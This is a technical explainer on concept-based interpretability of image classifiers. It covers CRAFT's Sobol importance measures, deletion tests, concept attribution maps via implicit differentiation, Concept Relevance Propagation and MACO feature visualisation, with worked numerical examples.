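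Sᵢ = E[ Var(Y | M₋ᵢ) ] / Var(Y)

M₋ᵢ stands for the random numbers of all concepts except concept i. The numerator is the variance of the output when these numbers are fixed and only Mᵢ varies, averaged (E) over many choices of the fixed numbers. The denominator is the variance of the output when all the numbers vary. An index of 0 means that weakening the concept never changes the output, and an index of 1 means that all of the variance involves the concept.

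A concept's total index includes its interactions with other concepts. Suppose a network needs both wheels and a windscreen to recognise a car, so that the output is the product M₁M₂. The wheels alone account for 3/7 of the variance, the windscreen alone for another 3/7, and their interaction for the remaining 1/7. The total index counts that 1/7 for both concepts, which gives 4/7 each. These add up to 8/7, so total indices can't be read as percentages of a whole.

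With 25 concepts, about 34 million groups could interact. CRAFT avoids examining each one by using the Jansen estimator, which compares pairs of masks that differ in a single concept. The average squared difference between the two outputs, divided by twice the total variance, approximates that concept's total index. In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues use 32 masks. Each needs one run of h for itself and one for each concept, so 25 concepts take 32 × 26 = 832 runs per picture. This is practical because h contains only the last part of the network. To rank the concepts for a class, one can average the indices over its pictures.

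Fel and colleagues prefer this to TCAV's derivatives because neural network gradients are noisy, especially in layers further from the output. A derivative also describes only the effect of a tiny change, whereas a mask can remove a concept almost completely.

But a mask can only weaken concepts already present in a picture. If a picture's coefficient for a concept is zero, the concept's index is also zero, even if adding the concept would change the prediction. The masks also vary the concepts independently, although many of them occur together in real pictures. Foam on an espresso rarely appears without the coffee. In an earlier layer, h may therefore receive combinations of activations that no picture produces, and its response to them may be a poor guide to how it processes real ones.

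### How the measures differ

The two concepts from the worked example, W₁ = (2, 1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 3), show how much the ranking depends on the measure. The numbers are invented. If the layer is the penultimate one and the class weights are w = (1, 0, −1), one unit of concept 1 changes the logit by w·W₁ = 2, and one unit of concept 2 changes it by w·W₂ = −3.

For a picture with the coefficients (1, 1), the masked output is Y = b + 2M₁ − 3M₂. A number spread evenly between 0 and 1 has a variance of 1/12, and multiplying it by a constant multiplies the variance by the square of that constant. The total variance is therefore 4/12 + 9/12 = 13/12, and the Sobol indices are 4/13 and 9/13. The table adds a second picture, which contains twice as much of concept 1:

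| Measure | Picture A, coefficients (1, 1) | Picture B, coefficients (2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient × input | +2 and −3 | +4 and −3 |
| Total Sobol index | 4/13 and 9/13 | 16/25 and 9/25 |
| Gradient | +2 and −3 | +2 and −3 |
| TCAV count | 1 and 0 | 1 and 0 |

In picture A, the Sobol index ranks concept 2 first because it has the larger effect on the prediction, even though it counts against the class. A user who takes the top concept as the main reason for the prediction will mistake evidence against the class for evidence in its favor. Strongly negative concepts are probably uncommon in a CRAFT bank, but they matter when someone wants to know why the network nearly gave a different answer.

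Gradient × input multiplies the derivative by the coefficient, so it keeps both the sign and the size of the effect. The plain gradient ignores how much of the concept is present, so it gives the same values for both pictures. The TCAV count keeps only the sign, so twenty concepts in a bank of 25 might tie for first place.

### Removing and adding concepts

The usual way to test a ranking is to remove concepts and see how the output changes. In the deletion test, the researcher sets the coefficients to zero one after another, starting with the concept ranked most important. If the ranking is good, the logit falls quickly. The insertion test starts with every coefficient at zero and restores them in the same order, so a good ranking makes the logit rise quickly. Petsiuk and colleagues designed both tests for pixels.

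Fel and colleagues ran the concept versions of both tests on ResNet50V2, using 100,000 randomly chosen ImageNet pictures for each of five random seeds. The Sobol ranking gave steeper curves than the TCAV ranking in both tests, and still did when they replaced NMF with PCA or two other decompositions. The result is convincing but limited, because TCAV is not a strong baseline here. It was designed to test whether a concept has a consistent effect, not how large the effect is.

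In *A Holistic Approach*, Fel and colleagues compared eight measures at four depths of a ResNet50. They added a third test, μFidelity, which removes random groups of concepts and correlates the drop in the output with their summed importance. On average, the measures did better on all three tests the closer the layer was to the output. For the penultimate layer, Fel and colleagues proved that four of the measures are optimal: gradient × input, integrated gradients, occlusion (removing one concept at a time and recording the drop) and RISE.

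The proof depends on linearity. In the penultimate layer, as in ICE, the logit computed from the concepts is a constant plus one term per concept, uᵢ(w·Wᵢ). Removing a concept removes its term and leaves the others unchanged. Removing the three largest terms therefore lowers the logit as far as three removals can. The best four removals are those three plus the next largest, so a single order is best at every step. In an earlier layer, two concepts might be redundant, so that removing either has no effect but removing both destroys the prediction. The best pair might then not include the best single concept, and the proof no longer works.

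In this layer, all four measures rank the concepts in this order. For gradient × input, the derivative with respect to uᵢ is w·Wᵢ, and multiplying it by uᵢ gives the concept's term. Occlusion gives the same number, because removing the concept lowers the logit by that term. Integrated gradients also gives the term, because it averages the derivative between zero and the actual coefficients, and the derivative is constant in this layer. (The published proof gets half the term, apparently by mistake, but a constant factor doesn't affect the order.) RISE gives half the term plus an amount that is the same for every concept.

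The other measures can produce a worse order. SmoothGrad reduces to the plain gradient and so ignores the coefficients. VarGrad, which measures how much the derivative varies between noisy copies, is zero for every concept because the derivative doesn't vary. The Sobol index of a concept is its squared term divided by the sum of all the squared terms. Squaring removes the sign, so a concept with a negative term can rank too high. In picture A, the Sobol order removes concept 2 first, which raises the logit from b − 1 to b + 2. Removing concept 1 first would lower it to b − 3. For the rest of their paper, Fel and colleagues use integrated gradients instead of Sobol indices.

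The same arithmetic can extend to earlier layers if the network is built differently. *FaCT* (2025) uses B-cos networks, in which the output for each picture is a weighted sum of earlier activations, with weights that vary by picture. Removing concepts in order of their terms in this sum made the logit and the accuracy fall faster than removing them in order of gradients or Sobol indices. This held in early layers too, even when the test left in the few concepts that were always active. The method depends on the B-cos design, so it doesn't help explain an ordinary ResNet50.

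### What these tests cannot show

A perfect score doesn't show that the concepts are the right ones. In the penultimate layer, gradient × input would get a μFidelity correlation of 1 even with a bank of random vectors, because the logit would still be a sum of one term per vector. The tests can compare rankings of the same concepts, but they are poor for choosing between concept banks.

The network's answer also depends on the logits of the other classes. If a concept adds 2 to the logits of both "lemon" and "orange", it is important for "lemon" by any of these measures, yet it doesn't help the network choose between the two. Bhusal and colleagues therefore measure how quickly accuracy falls as they remove concepts, and how quickly it recovers as they add them to a blank representation. This is closer to what most users want to know, but the optimality theorem doesn't cover it, because accuracy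 depends on more than one class's logit.

Removal itself may cause part of the drop. *How to Explain your Unexplainable Video Anomaly Detector* (2026) summarises the evidence from tests on pixels. The ROAR benchmark showed that a classifier may do badly on a picture with missing parts because it was never trained on such pictures. ROAR retrains the classifier to separate this effect from the importance of the parts. Later work found that the shape of the removed region can also reveal the class. Deleting a concept leaves the picture intact, but in earlier layers it can produce activations that h has never received. This doesn't affect the arithmetic in the penultimate layer, where the logit is a weighted sum of the activations even when they are unusual.

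The same paper also points out that concept methods intervene inside the network they are explaining. The deletion test removes "grass" by subtracting the vector labeled "grass" in the explanation. This measures the vector's effect on the logit, but not what would happen if someone photographed the same dog on a carpet. If the vector also represents the outdoor light, the two experiments could give different results.

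### From a class to a single picture

A ranking for a whole class can hide why the network made a single prediction, especially a wrong one. Measures like gradient × input give each concept an importance score in each picture, and Fel and colleagues use these scores to describe a class in more detail. They find the most important concept in each picture. A concept's prevalence depends on the number of pictures in which it ranks first. Its reliability is the network's accuracy on those pictures.

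For "lemon", the texture of the peel was the most important concept in 90% of the pictures. Where a pile of round, yellow objects was the most important concept, the network was right only 40% of the time. A single ranking would probably have placed the pile far below the peel without showing that it is a warning sign. But the figure of 40% may rest on few examples, because the other three concepts have to share the remaining 10% of the pictures. Depending on how these pictures were selected, the figure could mean either that 60% of those the network classified as lemons show something else, or that the network missed 60% of those that show real lemons.

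Prevalence counts only the pictures in which a concept ranks first. A concept that comes a close second in every picture therefore has a prevalence of zero, although it may contribute more to the class overall than one that ranks first in a few pictures.

Fel and colleagues show the whole class at once in a "strategic cluster graph". Each picture is a point, coloured by its most important concept. The UMAP algorithm arranges the points on a flat surface so that pictures with similar lists of importances tend to be neighbours. Pictures that look different can therefore be close together if the same concepts led to the prediction. For "zucchini", the graph separates pictures of the vegetable in a garden, its flower, its spotted skin, slices and stacks. The distances between separate groups are less informative, because UMAP mainly preserves neighbourhoods.

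The graph also helps explain the network's mistakes. The network classified an orange as a lemon because of its peel texture, and a cathedral roof as a lemon because its wedge shape resembles a slice. The first mistake is also a hint that the "peel texture" concept isn't mostly a response to yellow, since an orange should then express it less strongly. The explanation of the roof relies more on the name "wedge", which Fel and colleagues chose after looking at slices of lemon.

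### Reading the percentages on the LENS website

The LENS Project is a website by Fel and his colleagues that shows the ten most important concepts of a ResNet50 for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. According to its page *LENS Method*, it extracts the concepts with CRAFT at the last layer, so the relation between a concept and the decision is linear. The concepts for "espresso" include black coffee, foam, latte art patterns and the cup's handle, which the website describes as a bias.

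An importance of 30% means that a concept contributes 30% of the sum of a class's logits over all pictures classified as that class, not that it appears in 30% of those pictures. Suppose there are two pictures of espresso, each with a logit of 10. Foam has an importance of 30% if it contributes 3 to each logit, or 6 to one and nothing to the other. In the second case, one picture has no foam, so the concept can't help explain that picture's classification.

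The percentage also doesn't measure how much the concept helps the network choose "espresso" over other classes. The handle may contribute almost as much to the logit of "coffee mug" as to the logit of "espresso". Logits have no natural zero either. Adding 100 to the constants of all 1,000 classes would make each concept's share of the logit much smaller, but it would leave every probability unchanged, because the softmax depends only on the differences between logits. The percentages are therefore useful for comparing the concepts of one class, but it would be risky to conclude that the network relies more on a concept with 30% in one class than on a concept with 20% in another.

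### Sets of concepts instead of a ranking

A ranking is also awkward for concepts that can replace each other. Suppose a network answers "ship" if it detects either a harbour or open sea, and a picture shows a ship in a harbour with open sea behind it. Removing only one of the two concepts doesn't change the answer, so a test that removes one concept at a time would score both as irrelevant.

In *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models*, Canizales, Gopinath and colleagues (2026) look for sets of concepts instead. An abductive explanation is a set that is sufficient for the prediction, meaning the network gives the same answer if all other concepts are erased. A contrastive explanation is a set whose removal changes the answer. Both must be minimal, so no smaller subset also qualifies. In the imaginary example, {harbour} and {sea} are each sufficient,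 and the only contrastive explanation is {harbour, sea}.

Every contrastive set shares at least one concept with every abductive set. If they shared none, removing the contrastive set would leave the abductive set intact, and the prediction would stay the same. One of the search algorithms uses this overlap to find both kinds of explanation together.

The search is still enormous, because 300 concepts have 2³⁰⁰ subsets. Proving that a set is sufficient would also require checking every combination of the remaining concepts. Canizales and colleagues avoid this by assuming that restoring an erased concept never changes the answer if it was the original one. They can then test a set by erasing all the other concepts at once and running h once. They report evidence that supports the assumption, but concepts that count against a class can violate it. In picture B above, the logit is b + 4 − 3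 = b + 1. If the class needs a logit of at least b to win, it wins with both concepts and also with neither. But with only concept 2 restored, the logit falls to b − 3 and the answer changes.

This method starts from a list of words, unlike CRAFT. CLIP turns each word into a vector, and a linear map translates between CLIP's activations and those of the classifier. Canizales and colleagues tested CLIP itself, ResNet18 and the older convolutional network VGG19 on ten classes of animals and objects and on satellite photographs. The set {harbour} was one of the sufficient sets for correctly classified ships.

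A single picture can have many sufficient sets of concepts. For correctly classified cars, one search found an average of 43 per picture, and also testing the sets found for other pictures raised the average to 548. For lakes that VGG19 mistook for pasture, the average was over 10,000. These are too many to read, but a few sets apply to most pictures. In each of the four main cases, five or fewer sets covered every picture when concepts were erased with the right method. Sets of one or two concepts generally applied to more pictures than larger sets did.

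Some of the most common sets are odd. For CLIP's correct answers on ships, one was {boat, sausage, wreck, sea}, and {fairy} was among the top explanations for fields of annual crops. Canizales and colleagues use such sets to detect when a network relies on irrelevant features. That may sometimes be right, but perhaps the vector for "sausage" also responds to long, rounded shapes such as hulls. They suggest that VGG19's less plausible explanations may come from the map between the networks rather than from VGG19.

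The sets also depend on how one erases a concept. One method changes the activations as little as possible while making them orthogonal to the erased concept vectors. Another, SPLiCE, rebuilds the activations from a few concepts and leaves out the erased ones. For VGG19, this rebuilding often changed the prediction even when nothing had been erased, much as CRAFT's reconstruction lost most of the trains in *FACE*. Canizales and colleagues therefore dropped SPLiCE for that network. A third method, LEACE, prevents any linear classifier from detecting the erased concept. With LEACE, they found no sufficient sets in any of the four main cases within their limits on time and set size. A set is therefore minimal or sufficient only relative to a particular vocabulary and erasure method.

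## Locating a concept in an image

For the astronaut photograph, CRAFT's coefficients show how much "dirt" and "ski pants" the picture contains, and the importance scores show how much each concept affects the logit of "shovel". Neither gives their locations, so Fel and colleagues make a separate heat map for each concept, called a concept attribution map. An ordinary heat map traces the logit of a class back to the pixels, while a concept attribution map traces back the concept's coefficient. The map for "dirt" therefore marks the pixels that led CRAFT to detect "dirt", whether the concept raised or lowered the logit.

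Most heat map methods only need a number that depends on the picture, so in principle they work for a coefficient as well as for a logit. But gradient-based methods also need the derivative of that number, and a coefficient has no simple formula to differentiate. CRAFT finds it for each new picture by solving a non-negative least squares problem with an iterative search.

Unrolling differentiates every step of this search. *Efficient and Modular Implicit Differentiation* (Blondel, Berthet and colleagues, 2021) explains that this requires rewriting the solver in software that can compute derivatives, and that the memory needed usually grows with the number of steps. Implicit differentiation instead uses only the conditions that hold at the solution.

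### Differentiating through the solution

At the best coefficients, a tiny change in any positive coefficient neither raises nor lowers the error, and increasing any zero coefficient would not lower it. These are the Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) conditions for this problem. *SDPRLayers*, a robotics paper that uses the same technique, notes that in a convex problem such conditions are necessary and sufficient for the best solution, so solving them is equivalent to solving the original problem.

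Take the two concepts from the earlier example, W₁ = (2, 1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 3), and a picture with activations (2, 2, 3). Its coefficients are (1, 1). Both are positive, so the derivative of the squared error with respect to each coefficient must be zero. This gives two equations:

5u₁ + u₂ = 2a₁ + a₂

u₁ + 10u₂ = a₂ + 3a₃

The coefficients 5 and 10 on the left are the squared lengths of the concept vectors, and the coefficient 1 is their dot product. The numbers on the right, 6 and 11, are the dot products of this picture's activations with each concept vector.

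If the activations change slightly, the coefficients must change so that both equations still hold. The two sides of each equation must therefore change at the same rate. When only the first channel changes, this means

5(∂u₁/∂a₁) + ∂u₂/∂a₁ = 2

∂u₁/∂a₁ + 10(∂u₂/∂a₁) = 0

The solution is 20/49 for the first coefficient and −2/49 for the second. Doing the same for the other two channels gives the full gradients, (20, 9, −3)/49 for concept 1 and (−2, 4, 15)/49 for concept 2. For a bank of any size, the linear system is

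(WᵀW)J = Wᵀ

where W contains only the concepts with positive coefficients, and J has a row of derivatives for each of them. Concepts with a coefficient of zero get a row of zeros.

The −3 comes from concept 2, which uses the third channel even though concept 1 doesn't. A rise in that channel increases the coefficient of concept 2. Concept 2 then accounts for more of the second channel, which the two concepts share, and leaves less of it for concept 1. A concept's map therefore depends on which other concepts are in the bank.

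The last step uses the chain rule to combine these derivatives with the network's own. If brightening a pixel raises the first channel at a rate of 1 and the third at a rate of 2, the coefficient of concept 1 rises at a rate of (20 − 6)/49 = 2/7. To avoid computing each channel's derivative separately, the software can take the gradient v of one coefficient, form the dot product g(x)·v with v held constant, and run an ordinary backward pass from that number to the pixels. This takes one backward pass per concept.

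Fel and colleagues write their formula for the whole factorisation, in which both U and W depend on the activations. To explain a new picture, they keep W fixed. This also matters for the derivatives, because if W could vary too, doubling a concept vector and halving its coefficients would leave the product unchanged, so the conditions alone wouldn't determine how a coefficient changes.

### Why the constraint matters

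A simpler way to get the derivatives would be to drop the constraint and use ordinary least squares, which has a direct formula, the pseudo-inverse. Fel and colleagues reject it because it ignores the rule that coefficients can't be negative. For the picture above, this makes no difference, because both coefficients are positive anyway. For a picture with activations (2, 0, 0), it does:

| | Ordinary least squares | With the constraint |
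|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of concept 1 | 40/49 ≈ 0.82 | 0.8 |
| Coefficient of concept 2 | −4/49 ≈ −0.08 | 0 |
| Gradient for concept 1 | (0.41, 0.18, −0.06) | (0.4, 0.2, 0) |
| Gradient for concept 2 | (−0.04, 0.08, 0.31) | (0, 0, 0) |

The values for concept 1 barely differ. But for concept 2, ordinary least squares gives a gradient with a large entry for the third channel, so a gradient map based on it could highlight regions for a concept that CRAFT didn't detect. Such cases are common, since nearly half of NMF's coefficients were zero in the comparison on ResNet50. The constrained gradient is the pseudo-inverse of a smaller bank that leaves out the undetected concepts.

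The zero gradient is correct but can mislead. If the third channel of this picture rose from 0, the coefficient of concept 2 would stay at zero until the channel reached 4/15, about 0.27, and then start to rise. A blank gradient map shows that tiny changes to the picture wouldn't make the concept appear, but a slightly larger change might. At 4/15 the derivative doesn't exist because the slopes on the two sides differ, though real activations almost never fall exactly on such a point.

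### What the map contains

Fel and colleagues made their maps for "chain saw" with Grad-CAM. If CRAFT averages the activations over the grid before it solves for the coefficients, one can check what such a map contains, much as with the logit. Imagine a grid with two cells instead of 49, whose average is the picture from before. Use the same class weights as in the discussion of importance, (1, 0, −1):

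| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations | (4, 2, 0) | (0, 2, 6) | (2, 2, 3) |
| Map for concept 1 | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Map for concept 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Map for the class, without its constant | 4 | −6 | −1 |

Each entry in a concept's map is the dot product of one cell's activations with that concept's gradient. For concept 1, the entry for cell 1 is (20 × 4 + 9 × 2)/49 = 2. Grad-CAM would also divide by the number of cells and remove negative values. The concept's coefficient is the average of its map's entries, so the map shows how much each cell contributes to the coefficient.

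A simpler map would use the dot product with the concept vector itself. For concept 1, this gives 10 in cell 1 and 2 in cell 2, so cell 2 would be faintly highlighted even though it contains only concept 2. The dot product counts the shared channel for both concepts, whereas least squares divides it between them.

The concept maps also add up to the class map. One unit of concept 1 changes the logit by 2 and one unit of concept 2 by −3, so the 4 in cell 1 is 2 × 2 and the −6 in cell 2 is 2 × (−3). In real pictures, the class map would also include a remainder from the activations that the bank doesn't reproduce. CRAFT thus joins "what" to "where" at the last convolutional layer by splitting an ordinary heat map into one part per concept. In earlier layers the parts no longer add up exactly, because h isn't linear there.

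Fel and colleagues call CRAFT the first concept-based method to produce concept attribution maps, which is true only if the maps must be traced back through the factorisation. ICE already had a coefficient for every grid cell, and participants in its study saw images with one concept highlighted. CRAFT's contribution is to let researchers apply any heat map method to the coefficient, including methods that give finer maps than the grid.

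### Hiding regions instead

A method such as RISE can locate a concept without the gradient by hiding random parts of the picture, computing the new activations and solving for the coefficients again. A pixel's score is then the concept's average coefficient, instead of the average class probability, over the masks that leave the pixel visible. In the two-cell example, suppose that hiding a cell sets its activations to zero. Hiding cell 1 leaves an average of (0, 1, 3) and changes the coefficients to (0, 1), so the first concept disappears. Hiding cell 2 leaves an average of (2, 1, 0) and changes them to (1, 0), so the second concept disappears.

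Masking requires running g thousands of times and solving a small least squares problem for each run. But each solution contains the coefficients of all the concepts, so one set of masks is enough for the whole bank. Masking also measures the effect of large changes, which a derivative can't do. However, the bank may fit the activations of a partly hidden picture poorly, and the map doesn't show this.

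### Concept Relevance Propagation

*From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* (Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues, 2022) gets concept maps without a factorisation by treating each channel as a concept. It builds on layer-wise relevance propagation, a heat map method that distributes the logit backwards through the network. Each neuron passes its share, called its relevance, to its inputs in proportion to their contributions. If a neuron has a relevance of 8 and its two inputs contributed 3 and 1 to its sum, they receive 6 and 2.

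Their method, CRP, adds a filter at a chosen layer. It sets the relevance of every channel to zero except the selected one and then continues to the pixels:

Rᵢ←ⱼ = (zᵢⱼ / zⱼ) · Rⱼ · δⱼ

Here zᵢⱼ is the contribution of input i to neuron j, zⱼ is the sum of these contributions, Rⱼ is the neuron's relevance, and δⱼ is 1 if the neuron belongs to the selected channel and 0 otherwise. The basic rule preserves total relevance, so the finished map sums to the channel's contribution to the logit.

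A CRP map is specific to a class, unlike a map of CRAFT's coefficients. Achtibat and colleagues found four channels in VGG-16, an older convolutional network, that all responded to buttons or keys, often in the same places. For the class "remote control", the two channels for round buttons had positive relevance and a channel for keyboard layouts had negative relevance. For "laptop", the signs were nearly reversed. A map of where each channel is active would not have shown this difference.

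In another example, an ordinary heat map for a picture of a safe highlighted a horizontal band across the middle, where the picture had a watermark. The most relevant channels in that region responded to white strokes, especially in lettering. Switching off the 20 most relevant channels there reduced the network's confidence somewhat, but it could still recognise the safe. One of these channels also helped the network recognise "mop", "whistle" and "can opener", whose pictures contained similar watermarks. The same channel helped it recognise pumas by their whiskers, which are a legitimate feature.

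The drawback is that a single channel has to stand for a concept. In the three-channel example, the second channel belongs to both concepts, so its CRP map would mix them. Achtibat and colleagues acknowledge that a group of channels may encode a concept together. CRP can select several channels at once, but the user has to know which ones belong together.

CRP was also tested on people. Participants judged whether a thick black border around a picture had affected a network's prediction, with 25 people for each explanation method. One of the two networks in the test had learned to use the border. With CRP, participants recognised 89.1% of the cases in which the border mattered and 72.6% of those in which it didn't. The figures were 74.9% and 52.6% with Grad-CAM, and close to the 50% expected from guessing with integrated gradients. CRP's advantage in accuracy was significant, but participants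 rated its explanations the least clear.

The CRP group saw example pictures as well as maps, so the study can't show how much the maps alone helped. Participants also knew which feature to look for, unlike someone investigating the astronaut photograph.

### What carries over from ordinary heat maps

A concept map is a heat map, so it has the problems of the method that produced it. Implicit differentiation gives the exact derivative of the coefficient with respect to the activations, but the gradient of g is still noisy. With guided backpropagation, a map for "dirt" might mostly follow the outlines in the photograph. CRP depends on the proportional rule, which can assign large relevances of opposite sign when contributions nearly cancel. If two inputs contribute 3 and −2, for example, the rule splits a relevance of 8 into 24 and −16. Modified rules reduce the problem, but then the map depends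 on the choice of rule.

Coarse maps can also put a concept in the wrong place. A grid cell in a late layer responds to much more of the image than the square it covers on the map, so the pixels under a bright square may not be the ones that activated the concept.

Display settings also affect what a concept map appears to show. By default, Fel and colleagues' library shows only the values above the 90th percentile of each concept's map, so a concept that fills the picture can appear as a patch covering a tenth of it. The Kempner Institute's *Visualization Modules*, part of another library for concept extraction, include a similar percentile threshold. When Fel and colleagues' library plots maps for several pictures, it chooses concepts by their importance for the whole class unless the user supplies other scores, so some maps may show concepts that hardly affected the prediction for that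 picture.

A concept map does not establish what the concept is. If the map for "ski pants" highlights an astronaut's legs, the location does not confirm the name, because the map would be identical under any other name that fits the same pixels.

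## Generating an image that shows a concept: MACO

Suppose the ten crops with the highest coefficients for a concept all show someone's jeans in front of a lawn. The concept might respond to denim, legs, the colour blue, folds in cloth or the grass. Feature visualisation, or activation maximisation, is one way to find out which. It starts from a meaningless image and changes it step by step to activate the concept more strongly. If the result is full of blue weave and contains no legs or grass, the concept can respond strongly without them.

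Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert (2017), in *Feature Visualization*, argue that optimisation separates the causes of an activation from things that merely tend to appear with them in photographs. Fel makes the same argument for concepts, writing that generated images give a "more causal view" than crops. Optimisation can also produce images that no collection of photographs contains. When Olah and colleagues optimised an image for the sum of a unit for mosaics and a unit for black-and-white pictures, they got a black-and-white mosaic.

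A single generated image may show only one of the things that activate a unit. For one unit of GoogLeNet, an earlier convolutional network, Olah and colleagues generated an image with eyes and downward curves that looked like the top of a dog's head. They then generated several images together, penalising similarity between them. Some of these had no eyes and one had upward curves, which suggested that the unit mostly responds to fur. A photograph that activated the unit supported this, since it showed a spoon with a colour and texture like dog fur. However, the penalty can also add unrelated details to make the images differ. Crops provide variety without that risk and can also show weaker activations, so it makes sense to look at both crops and generated images.

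### Why simple optimisation produces noise

Training adjusts a network's weights while the pictures stay the same. Feature visualisation keeps the weights and adjusts the picture. If L(x) is the number to maximise, such as a logit or the activation of a channel, gradient ascent repeats the step

x ← x + η∇L(x)

where ∇L(x) is the list of derivatives of L with respect to the pixels and η sets the size of the step.

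Without further restrictions, this produces an image full of noise and fine patterns that the network still responds to strongly. The response can be strong because many small changes add up. A picture of 224 × 224 pixels contains 150,528 numbers. If the logit's derivative with respect to each number is 0.01 or −0.01, changing every number by 0.01 in the right direction raises the logit by about 15. The changes don't have to form anything a person would recognise. The result resembles an adversarial example, a picture altered slightly to make a classifier give a wrong answer.

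Olah and colleagues say they don't fully understand why the patterns are so fine. They think this is partly because some layers skip positions or pool them. As the gradient passes back through these layers to the pixels, it picks up a checkerboard pattern, which gradient ascent then adds to the image.

### Earlier remedies and their biases

One remedy is to subtract a penalty for unrealistic images:

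x* = argmax [ L(x) − λR(x) ]

Here x* is the image with the highest value, R measures how unrealistic an image is, and λ sets the weight of the penalty. R might add up the differences between neighbouring pixels. Blurring the image after each step has a similar effect. Both methods suppress noise, but they also suppress edges, fur and the weave of a fabric. If the final image lacks fine detail, users can't tell whether the network ignores it or the method removed it. Filters that blur everything except edges reduce this problem somewhat.

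Another remedy is to shift, rotate or rescale the image slightly at random before each step. This favours patterns that still activate the target after such changes, which most noise doesn't do. But if a network relied on a thin line along the edge of its training pictures, the random shifts might also keep that line out of the image.

Olah and colleagues combine random transformations with a different way of describing the image. The Fourier transform, F, breaks an image down into wave patterns, from broad ones that vary slowly across the picture to fine ones that alternate from pixel to pixel. Its inverse, F⁻¹, adds the waves up again. Instead of adjusting pixels, they adjust a list of numbers z that describes the waves:

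x = F⁻¹(z ⊙ w)

The scale factors w are larger for broad waves, so broad waves grow faster. Suppose w is 1 for a broad wave and 0.1 for a fine one, and L has the same derivative with respect to both waves. In one step of plain gradient ascent, the fine wave changes a hundredth as much as the broad one, because w scales both the derivative with respect to z and the effect of changing z on the wave. This changes the path of the search but doesn't rule out any image, so fine waves still build up eventually if the gradient keeps pointing towards stronger fine waves.

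The Fourier method seems to make fine waves too strong with newer networks. Fel, Boissin and colleagues (2023), in *Unlocking Feature Visualization for Deeper Networks with Magnitude Constrained Optimization*, used the method to generate ten images for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes with a vision transformer. On average, fine waves were much stronger in these images than in ImageNet photographs. Fel and colleagues didn't find this in older networks such as VGG, and suspect that the method's scale factors no longer work when a network is too deep.

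The most realistic images come from searching only the pictures that a generative model, a network trained to produce pictures, can make. But a generator trained on photographs might add a shovel to an image of "dirt" because the two often occur together. This would reintroduce the correlations that optimisation was supposed to remove, and users couldn't tell whether the shovel came from the classifier or the generator.

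### Magnitude and phase

MACO (magnitude constrained optimisation) is Fel and colleagues' attempt to remove the noise without a generator. It treats an image as a sum of waves, each with a magnitude (its strength) and a phase (how far it is shifted).

Two rows of four pixels, (1, 0, 0, 0) and (½, ½, ½, −½), show the difference. Each is a sum of three patterns:

| Pattern | Strength | In (1, 0, 0, 0) | In (½, ½, ½, −½) |
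|---|---|---|---|
| Constant | ¼ | (1, 1, 1, 1) | (1, 1, 1, 1) |
| One wave across the row | ½ | (1, 0, −1, 0) | (0, 1, 0, −1) |
| Two waves across the row | ¼ | (1, −1, 1, −1) | (1, −1, 1, −1) |

In the first row, the first pixel sums to ¼ + ½ + ¼ = 1 and the second to ¼ + 0 − ¼ = 0. The waves in the second row have the same strengths, but the middle wave is shifted one pixel to the right, a quarter of its length. This shift alone turns a single bright dot into three grey pixels and a dark one.

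In the first row, all three patterns peak at the first pixel, which creates the dot. Edges and outlines in photographs also form where many waves line up. The magnitudes determine how much broad and fine variation a picture contains, while the phases determine where the shapes are.

The evidence from experiments with people that phase matters more than magnitude for recognising objects is less uniform than Fel and colleagues suggest. One paper they cite, by Guyader and colleagues (2004), calls rapid scene categorisation "an amplitude-based process" in its title, where amplitude means magnitude. Such experiments are also only indirect evidence about a network, which may respond to magnitudes that people hardly notice.

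### How MACO works

MACO gives every wave the average magnitude it has in ImageNet photographs and searches only for the phases:

r = average of |F(x)| over the photographs

φ* = argmax E[ L(τ(F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ)))) ]

x* = F⁻¹(r·e^(iφ*))

Here r is the list of magnitudes, φ is the list of phases, and r·e^(iφ) is the standard way to write waves with these magnitudes and phases. τ is a random alteration of the image, and E is the average over such alterations. The procedure is as follows:

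1. Calculate r once. It can be reused for any target.
2. Choose a random phase for each wave.
3. Build the image from r and the phases. Add random noise between −0.1 and 0.1 to each pixel, cut out a random crop that covers about a quarter of the image on average, and resize it for the network.
4. Calculate the gradient of L with respect to the phases and adjust them.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 until there have been 256 steps, then build the final image without noise or cropping.

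Since the magnitudes never change, fine waves can't build up, however strongly the gradient pushes towards them. MACO also needs no penalty weight λ and adjusts half as many numbers as the Fourier method. Fel and colleagues use two kinds of random alteration, while the software for the Fourier method uses ten.

*Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025) applies MACO to groups of neurons that contribute to a prediction, on the grounds that fixed magnitudes keep the image "within the natural image distribution". Fel and colleagues make much the same claim, but it is too strong, because the random-phase image at the start of the procedure already has natural magnitudes and shows no objects. MACO guarantees a natural amount of broad and fine variation, but anything else that makes the image look natural has to come from the network.

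The constraint also prevents any wave from being weaker or stronger than average. An image of clear sky must therefore contain as much fine detail as an average photograph. Nor can MACO fill a whole image with a single regular pattern, such as evenly spaced stripes. In the four-pixel example, the row (1, −1, 1, −1) consists entirely of the finest wave, so no choice of phases can produce it from the magnitudes in the table. In a real image, MACO can still draw stripes in one region by combining many waves.

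### Aiming at a concept

To visualise a concept, one has to choose an L that measures how well an image matches the concept vector Wⱼ. The dot product g(x)·Wⱼ is an obvious candidate, but it can be large just because many channels are active. In *CRAFT*'s appendix, Fel and colleagues multiply it by the cosine similarity, which depends only on direction:

L(x) = (g(x)·Wⱼ) × (g(x)·Wⱼ) / (‖g(x)‖ ‖Wⱼ‖)

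The two concepts from the earlier example, W₁ = (2, 1, 0) and W₂ = (0, 1, 3), show the effect. One image contains only concept 1 and the other contains both:

| Activations | Dot product with W₁ | Cosine similarity | L |
|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1, 0) | 5 | 1 | 5 |
| (2, 2, 3) | 6 | 0.65 | 3.9 |

The dot product alone would score the mixed image higher, because concept 2 also uses the second channel, but the combined objective scores the pure image higher. Cosine similarity alone wouldn't be enough either, since an image with activations of (0.02, 0.01, 0) also has a similarity of 1 although it barely activates the layer.

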